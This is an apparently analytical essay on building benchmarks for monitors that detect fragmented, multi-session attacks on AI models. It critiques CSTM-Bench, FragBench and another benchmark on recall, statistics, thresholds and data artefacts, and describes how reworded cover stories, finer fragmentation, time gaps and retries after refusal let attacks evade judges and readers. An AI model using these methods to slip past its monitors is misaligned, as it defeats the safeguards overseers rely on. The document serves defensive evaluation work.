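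In 6 of the other 14 campaigns, the full-log reader misses an attack even though the judge still flags one of its sessions. The rewriter changed only 90 of the 629 sessions in the attack scenarios, although Azarafrooz, who calls this effect dilution, says that most sessions in such a campaign had been reworded to look like authorised work. Most of the other sessions were harmless from the start, so rewording hardly changed the amount of harmless material. It reduced the number of openly suspicious sessions from about 4.3 per campaign to about 1.6 in the campaigns where any remained. The full-log reader had already missed two of the six attacks before the rewording, so only four of the misses are new.

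The table also shows that the buffer reader loses much of its recall on fully reworded campaigns, although Azarafrooz presents it as the only detector whose recall survives the rewording. It catches 6 of these 12 campaigns, down from 11 before the rewording, which is almost as large a drop as the full-log reader's. Nearly all of its lead comes from the other 14 campaigns, in which at least one session still looks bad by itself. Its filter probably makes such a session easier to notice by leaving out routine messages, but this helps much less once the attacker has reworded every suspicious session.

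In one reworded campaign, the user's identity changes between sessions. The full-log reader caught the attack but the buffer reader missed it, probably because the new wording was so close to ordinary work that the filter didn't admit the messages. Azarafrooz suggests that the softened messages no longer ranked among the top 50, but that can't be the reason, because the whole scenario has only 25 messages.

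With so few campaigns, most of these results again only indicate a direction. The comparison between the two readers is somewhat stronger because both were tested on the same attacks. The buffer reader caught seven attacks that the full-log reader missed, and the reverse happened once. If the readers were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the buffer reader would occur about one time in 28. Part of the difference may come from the buffer reader's separate instructions.

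Another caveat is that the judge, both readers and the rewriter are all Anthropic's Claude models, and Azarafrooz doesn't claim that the same rewordings would work on GPT or Gemini models. The judge and the two readers even use the same model, so a cover story that works on one may well work on the others. The prompts were also untuned first drafts. Telling the reader to distrust claims of authorisation might help it catch some of the attacks it missed, but it would probably also flag honest security testers. The reworded split can't be used to measure those false alarms, because none of its harmless scenarios have similar cover stories.

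### Checking that a reworded request still asks for the same thing

A rewriter that tries to satisfy a judge can easily do so by making the request harmless. Suppose the original message tells an assistant to send customer records to a certain address, and the new one asks whether the address is spelled correctly. The new message keeps the address but no longer contains the attack, so a detector that lets it through is correct. In CSTM-Bench, the rewriter itself lists the traces it kept. Anyone can check the published list, but that doesn't establish that an assistant would still carry out the harmful step.

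Sun and colleagues have a stronger check for the 91-task benchmark, which works because their fragments ask for small pieces of code. They sent each reworded request to the model and ran the code it returned. The code had to pass the same tests as the answer to the original request, give the same result every time and leave its input data unchanged. In the bakery example, this would mean asking the assistant the question about the thermometer and checking whether it gives the oven temperature.

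Of 45,877 variants of 1,152 original requests, 26,817 (58%) passed. The variants covered four language conditions, eight kinds of harmless setting, six organisations, five registers and three writing models. Some failures must be errors by the model that answered, but such errors probably don't explain a failure rate as high as 42%, because 86% of the original requests had passed on their only attempt, in a pool that included harder tasks. Many variants had presumably lost or obscured something the code needed. A benchmark that skipped this check might count them as successful evasions.

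A certified variant may still contain other requests, and because the tests cover one piece at a time, pieces from differently worded requests may not fit together. The check also removes any wording the model misinterprets, including some that a better model would interpret correctly. It only works when a program can test the answers, so it is hard to apply to biology questions or to an agent's actions on a real system.

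In the 91-task benchmark, the attacker could also use certified variants as retries. In one check, when each piece got a single attempt, attack success was 8.75% against the classifier of word patterns and zero against the ledger with stored examples. When the attacker could send one certified variant after a refusal, success rose to 98.75% and 98.88%, respectively. Both detectors had apparently learned to recognise the original texts, partly through wording that reveals how the researchers produced them. The result shows that such recognition is brittle, but it doesn't isolate the effect of rewording, because a retry could also come from a different account or include different padding.

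### Recall against the amount of rewording

To plot recall against rewording, researchers would need to express the amount of rewording as a number. One candidate is the average distance between the $n$ fragments of a campaign,

$$D = 1 - \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} \cos(x_i, x_j),$$

where $x_i$ is the vector of fragment $i$. In the bakery example, $D$ is 0.02 for the plain questions and 0.16 for the reworded ones. For variants of a single fragment, the same formula would measure how much the paraphrases differ from each other.

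The main results from Azarafrooz, from Brown and colleagues, and from both papers by Sun and colleagues don't include a curve of recall against a number like this. Azarafrooz reports two points, before and after rewording. The TwinGate experiment also compares ordinary fragments with paraphrased ones. It varies the number of attempts, but more attempts don't mean that each fragment is reworded more heavily.

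Two points can't show whether recall falls gradually or suddenly. With a clustering monitor, it would probably fall suddenly. In the bakery example, the rival gains nothing from rewording the oven question until its similarity to the first cluster drops below 0.90, and then a small further change is enough to split his campaign. Such a monitor would therefore look robust in a benchmark that tested only mild paraphrases and useless in one that tested only strong paraphrases.

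## How should a benchmark vary these settings so that the results can be trusted?

Testing several strengths of rewording would show where recall starts to fall, but only if everything else stayed the same. Holding the rest constant is often impossible because changing one setting forces another to change.

Suppose the bakery's rival has 240 words of questions to ask. He splits them into 4 or 12 fragments and adds five cover tasks per fragment:

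| Quantity | 4 fragments | 12 fragments, same gap | 12 fragments, same duration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Words per fragment | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Total requests | 24 | 72 | 72 |
| Gap between fragments | 3 days | 3 days | about 20 hours |
| Time from first to last | 9 days | 33 days | 9 days |

If recall is lower with 12 fragments, the cause may be the finer split, the shorter text, the extra requests or the change in timing. A campaign of $n$ fragments at a regular gap $g$ lasts $(n-1)g$, so a benchmark cannot change the number of fragments while holding both the gap and the duration fixed. It can, however, run one version that keeps the gap fixed and another that keeps the duration fixed. With 12 fragments, these versions differ only in timing, so comparing them measures its effect.

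Fragment length is harder to deal with. An evaluator can pad the 20-word questions to 60 words, but the padding is harmless text, which may itself hide the fragments. Testing the short questions with and without padding would at least show how much the padding affects the results.

The levels of each setting also have to suit the detector, with time gaps on both sides of any limit it has. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) describes an AI agent that investigates intrusions and closes a session's record after 15 minutes. In one test, the intruder waited 20 minutes between looking around and retrieving data. The agent reconstructed both halves correctly but treated them as separate incidents. If a benchmark had used only gaps of 2, 5 and 10 minutes, or only gaps of 20, 60 and 180 minutes, waiting would have appeared to make no difference to this agent.

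### One setting at a time or every combination

A benchmark with four settings (number of fragments, time gap, cover tasks and rewording), each with an easy, a middle and a hard level, has $3^4 = 81$ possible combinations, or cells. A crossed design tests all of them. An evaluator who changes one setting at a time from an all-easy baseline tests $1 + 4 \times 2 = 9$.

The 9 cells can't reveal interactions, in which the effect of one setting depends on the level of another. Imagine a detector that connects two requests if they have similar wording or arrive within the same hour. Its campaign recall might look like this:

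| | Short gap | Long gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain wording | 90% | 88% |
| Reworded | 86% | 25% |

Changing one setting at a time tests every combination except waiting and rewording together, where recall is 25%. Adding the small losses from each change alone would predict a recall of 84%, and the detector would seem to withstand both. Actual recall is much lower because an attacker who does both breaks both connections at once.

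An interaction between settings can also hide the effect of one of them. In the 91-task benchmark, Sun and colleagues tested a judge that reviews neutral capability records, using traffic with few or many matched controls. With one control per attack request, attack success rose from 65% with a single attempt per piece to 100% with five. With 11.55 controls per attack request, it was already 100% with a single attempt. An evaluator who varied retries only in the traffic with more controls would have concluded that they don't help the attacker.

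Sun and colleagues could find this because they tested every combination of ten defences (counting no defence as one), four ways of grouping accounts, six densities of controls, three retry limits and two attack strategies, which gives 1,440 results. This was feasible because changing these settings mostly means rearranging existing requests. Even so, the unseen families alone required about 1.3 million new language-model calls on harmless requests. Changing the number of fragments or the wording takes more effort, because someone has to write new fragments and check that they still work.

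A benchmark that can't afford 81 cells could use 18:

| Cells | Number | What they measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All four settings easy | 1 | Starting point |
| One setting at its middle or hard level | 8 | Effect of each setting alone |
| More fragments together with more rewording | 4 | Whether rewording scatters a finely split campaign more |
| Longer gaps together with more cover tasks | 4 | Whether either one makes the other unnecessary |
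| All four settings hard | 1 | Signs of other interactions |

These two pairs of settings seem the most likely to interact. A clustering monitor needs several suspicious entries in one place, so its recall depends on both the number of fragments and their similarity. Gaps and cover tasks can both push earlier fragments out of a detector's memory, so adding the second has little effect if the first has already done this. If recall in the last cell is far from the value predicted from the other 17, the evaluator should test more combinations. Crossing all six pairs of settings takes 33 cells.

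### The hidden template in the 91-task benchmark

Even a well-designed set of cells is useless if a detector can tell attacks from controls by an artefact of how the researchers made the data. Sun and colleagues found such an artefact in their own benchmark, where all 11,393 matched controls began with the same 162 characters and none of the original attack requests did.

They measured the damage with AUROC, which earlier sections called AUC. It is the share of attack-control pairs in which the attack gets the higher score (ties count as half), so chance gives 0.5. For example, if two attacks score 0.9 and 0.6 and three controls score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the attack scores higher in 5 of the 6 pairs, so AUROC is 0.83. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold or on how rare attacks are, so it is useful for checking whether a score contains any information at all.

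The classifier of word patterns had an AUROC of 0.9999 on 81 original attack requests and 2,491 controls. After Sun and colleagues deleted the template, its AUROC fell to 0.489, with an uncertainty range of 0.424 to 0.554, which includes chance. The AUROC of the judge with a running summary fell from 0.991 to 0.533. Without this test, a paper could have reported that a simple stateless detector solves the problem. Sun and colleagues deleted more than the 162-character opening, however. They removed the whole block of background text that it began, typically about 1,900 characters, and a closing line. The experiment therefore shows that the classifier relied on the added text, but not how much of the effect came from the opening alone.

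The remedy is to rotate which request counts as the attack. Suppose ten people ask the bakery for the oven temperature, and the nine honest ones happen to write "Good morning" first, but the rival doesn't. A detector that blocks any request without the greeting stops only the rival. With rotation, the evaluator keeps the same requests and detector decisions but scores them ten times, each time counting a different request as the attack and the other nine as controls. The detector blocks the attack in one round and a control in each of the other nine. It therefore blocks 10% of attacks (1 of 10) and 10% of controls (9 of 90), so checking for the greeting no longer helps it tell attacks from controls.

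Sun and colleagues rotated the roles in 64 rounds, so that each request for a given piece was assigned the attacker role about equally often. With this rotation, the word classifier blocked attacks only 1.04 times as often as controls in the main test. Rotation is the right choice for testing whether a detector can tell who will combine the answers. But it also removes any clues that real attackers leave in their wording, so it can underestimate a detector that would use them in practice.

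Rotation did not fix every problem. Four of the language-model judges read only the first 400 characters of a request, and in 2,488 of the 2,491 controls those characters contained only background text, not the actual request. Their poor results in the main test are therefore weak evidence about judges that read the whole text.

The choice of writing model remained a second clue for telling attacks from controls. DeepSeek's model wrote 11,172 of the controls, and two Qwen models wrote the other 221. When Sun and colleagues collected 347 requests written by the attacker's own Qwen model, the word classifier separated them from DeepSeek's with an AUROC of 0.265. This is as informative as 0.735, because the scores can be reversed. The classifier tended to give the attacker's requests lower suspicion scores. Using the same writing models in the same proportions for attacks and controls would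 remove this clue.

Benchmark builders can look for such traces before the main experiment by training one small classifier on words and another on lengths alone. If either classifier separates attacks from their matched controls, the builders should find out why. These tests would also be an easy first step in the audit of FragBench's harmless chains that Mehta and colleagues left to future work.

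### How many campaigns are enough

Small benchmarks leave a lot of room for chance. On the reworded attacks in CSTM-Bench, the per-session judge caught 14 of 26 campaigns and the bounded-buffer reader caught 19. The Wilson interval gives a range of true rates that are compatible with such a result. For an observed share $p$ of $n$ campaigns, its limits are

$$\frac{p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

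with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. This gives about 35–71% for the judge and 54–86% for the buffer reader. The Wilson interval also works for perfect scores, where simpler formulas give a width of zero. Neither cross-session reader raised a false alarm on the 14 plain harmless scenarios, for example, but the interval for 0 of 14 extends up to 22%.

With rewording, the full-log reader's recall fell from 23 to 13 of 26. The intervals, 71–96% and 32–68%, do not overlap. Azarafrooz warns that they do, without calculating them, and so is too cautious about the effect of rewording.

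Overlap is also the wrong test when two detectors judge the same campaigns. Some campaigns are hard for both detectors and others are easy for both, and neither kind helps to decide which detector is better. A paired test uses only the campaigns on which they disagree. Azarafrooz's lists of missed attacks give these counts for the reworded campaigns:

| | Buffer reader catches | Buffer reader misses |
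| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge catches | 13 | 1 |
| Judge misses | 6 | 6 |

The two detectors had different results on seven campaigns, and the buffer reader did better on six of them. If the detectors were equally good, a split at least this favourable to the buffer reader would happen one time in 16. The same totals, 19 and 14, could also have come from a split of 5 to 0, for which that probability is one in 32, or 12 to 7, for which it is 18%. The separate intervals for the two detectors would be the same in all three cases, so a benchmark should publish the result for every campaign.

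The same test can compare one detector's results under two conditions. The full-log reader missed ten campaigns after rewording that it had caught in their original wording, and it caught no additional ones. If rewording made no difference, the chance that all ten changes would be misses is 1 in 1,024.

A benchmark's builders should work out how many campaigns they need before they start. Statistical power is the chance that a test detects an effect of a given size if it exists. To detect a fall in recall from $p_1$ to $p_2$ with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, using different campaigns in the two conditions, each condition needs about

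$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

campaigns, where $\bar p$ is the average of $p_1$ and $p_2$. For a fall from 80% to 65%, that is 138 campaigns per condition. With only 26 per condition, recall would have to fall from 80% to about 43% before the test had the same power.

Running the same campaigns in both conditions usually reduces the number of campaigns needed. If the detector catches 20% of campaigns only in the easier condition and 5% only in the harder one, recall again falls by 15 points, but about 85 campaigns are enough. Running 85 campaigns through the 18 cells takes 1,530 runs, compared with 6,885 for all 81 cells. An interaction is a difference between two falls in recall, so measuring it with the same precision takes about twice as many campaigns per cell when each cell uses separate campaigns.

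### Why reordered copies are not new samples

Replays of the same campaigns in a different order should not count towards these numbers. Brown and colleagues ran 50 attacks five times, each time with new harmless traffic, which gave 250 results but still only 50 attacks. If a detector recognises one attack by a clumsy phrase, it will probably recognise that attack all five times.

For $m$ campaigns with $k$ runs each, the effective number of independent results is roughly

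$$\frac{mk}{1+(k-1)c},$$

where $c$ is the correlation between runs of the same campaign. With 50 attacks and five runs, it is 250 if $c$ is 0, about 60 if $c$ is 0.8, and 50 if $c$ is 1. For a recall of 85%, treating the results as 250 independent campaigns gives an interval of 80–89%, while 50 campaigns give 73–92%. Replays are still useful for measuring how much the background traffic affects the detection of a given attack.

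The same caution applies to FragBench. Its 100 variations of each campaign change details such as names and addresses but keep the plan, so the benchmark still has 24 distinct campaigns, not 2,400.

Sun and colleagues handled this well. Their main test contains 1,275,392 decisions on matched controls, but these come from 2,491 requests replayed 512 times. They therefore calculated uncertainty from 19 clusters of related task families, drawing 19 at random with replacement, recomputing the result and repeating this 10,000 times. They resampled the 11 families of unseen tasks in the same way. The resulting ranges are wide. For the judge with descriptions of protected tasks, attack success on the unseen families was 48.6%, with a range of 29–68%. Adding more families would have narrowed this range, whereas more replays would have made little difference.

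### Thresholds that fail on new tasks

Sun and colleagues set their thresholds on 12 calibration families, with the 1% cap on blocked matched controls. At these fixed thresholds, the share of controls that two of the judges actually blocked varied enormously:

| Test | Judge with a running summary | Judge with descriptions of protected tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar kinds of task | 0.64% | 1.38% |
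| Unseen families, one attempt per piece | 64.73% | 19.04% |
| Unseen families, separate test with retries (results for the first attempt) | 16.29% | 1.32% |

The familiar test was too easy because 13 of its 19 clusters also appeared in the training data. A threshold that depended on those kinds of task could still look safe on this test.

The difference between the two tests on unseen families is just as important. For the second judge, Sun and colleagues attribute it to the size of the history searched for related requests, which was built from 302,592 control events in one test and 56,192 in the other. The same explanation probably applies to the first judge. A stateful monitor's threshold can therefore stop working when the amount of earlier traffic changes, even if the tasks stay the same. A benchmark should choose thresholds on a history about as long as the one in the final test, then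 repeat the test with shorter and longer histories.

Thresholds can also be too strict. When Sun and colleagues raised the limit on blocked controls to 10%, the best detector that stayed within it on the unseen families blocked only 0.66% of them. They also searched for the best thresholds on the unseen families, which helps to distinguish a badly set threshold from a detector with no useful signal.

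A benchmark can also easily compare detectors at different false positive rates by accident. Sun and colleagues report a whole curve of recall against false positives for TwinGate, but only single points for the fixed detectors. Each point can be compared with the curve only at the same false positive rate. Drawing the curve takes more work for stateful monitors. Brown and colleagues could try every threshold of their stateless monitor on stored scores, but reran the clustering monitor for each point.

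### Ranges that exist only on paper

A benchmark's data may not match the levels given in its description. CSTM-Bench lists 50 to 500 sessions for an attack type called "benign flood + needle", in which harmless sessions are meant to fill the detector's memory before the attack. The released scenario has 22 messages, so it can't have more than 22 sessions, less than half the stated minimum. Anyone who read only the description would wrongly think that the detectors had withstood at least 50 sessions.

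Filters can also change a setting's level after the researchers have chosen it. The rewriter in CSTM-Bench succeeded with 90 of the 113 sessions it tried to disguise, so only about 80% of those sessions have new wording in the reworded condition. Sun and colleagues avoid this problem for the density of matched controls by reporting the levels they achieved, such as 2.14, 3.77 and 7.04 controls per attack request in the main test.

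### A composite score that reverses the ranking

A single overall score can hide which detector is better at detection. CSTM-Bench combines its F1 score, based on attacks caught and false alarms, with a measure of how stable the detector's buffer is:

$$\text{CSTM} = 0.7\,F_1 + 0.3\,S.$$

Here $S$ is the share of buffer entries that keep their place from one check to the next. Azarafrooz includes it because a language model can reuse earlier computation as long as the beginning of its prompt stays the same. The per-session judge and the full-log reader have no buffer, so he gives both of them a placeholder value of 1. These are the results for the original wording:

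| Detector | F1 | $S$ | Composite score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bounded-buffer reader | 0.926 | 0.444 | 0.775 |
| Full-log reader | 0.812 | 1 (placeholder) | 0.868 |
| Per-session judge | 0.727 | 1 (placeholder) | 0.809 |

The buffer reader ranks first by F1 and last by the composite score. (The printed components of its composite score would give 0.781, not 0.775, but this doesn't affect the ranking.) Azarafrooz acknowledges that the composite scores of the buffer reader and the full-log reader aren't comparable and recommends comparing the two readers by F1.

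Replacing the placeholder with a measurement wouldn't fully solve the problem, because $S$ doesn't include the length of the prompt. A value near 1 might be correct for the full-log reader, since a log that only grows at the end keeps its beginning unchanged, but a long log can still take more compute to process than a short buffer that keeps changing. The ranking also depends on the weights. With these values, the buffer reader would rank above the full-log reader if F1 counted for more than about 83% of the score.

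The composite score also rewards detectors that catch nothing. Azarafrooz designed F1 to be zero for a detector that never raises an alarm, but with the placeholder such a detector still gets 0.30. In his results for single attacks, the full-log reader scores 0.30 on each of the three attacks it missed.

### A reporting checklist

Sun and colleagues recommend that evaluations state which requests a detector groups together, what evidence connects them, and whether new identities, retries or feedback from refusals change the result. A benchmark paper should also report:

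- the number of distinct harmful goals and task families, separately from the number of runs
- the lowest, median and highest level of each setting in the released data
- what stayed fixed when the number of fragments changed: fragment length, gap, duration or total requests
- the length or capacity of the detector's memory, next to the gaps and traffic in the test
- recall and false positive rate at the same threshold, with the unit of each
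- where the threshold came from, and the false positive rate it gave on new task families
- the share of matched controls blocked
- how well simple classifiers of words and lengths separate attacks from matched controls
- each detector's result on each campaign, so that readers can run paired tests
- every component of a composite score, with placeholders marked
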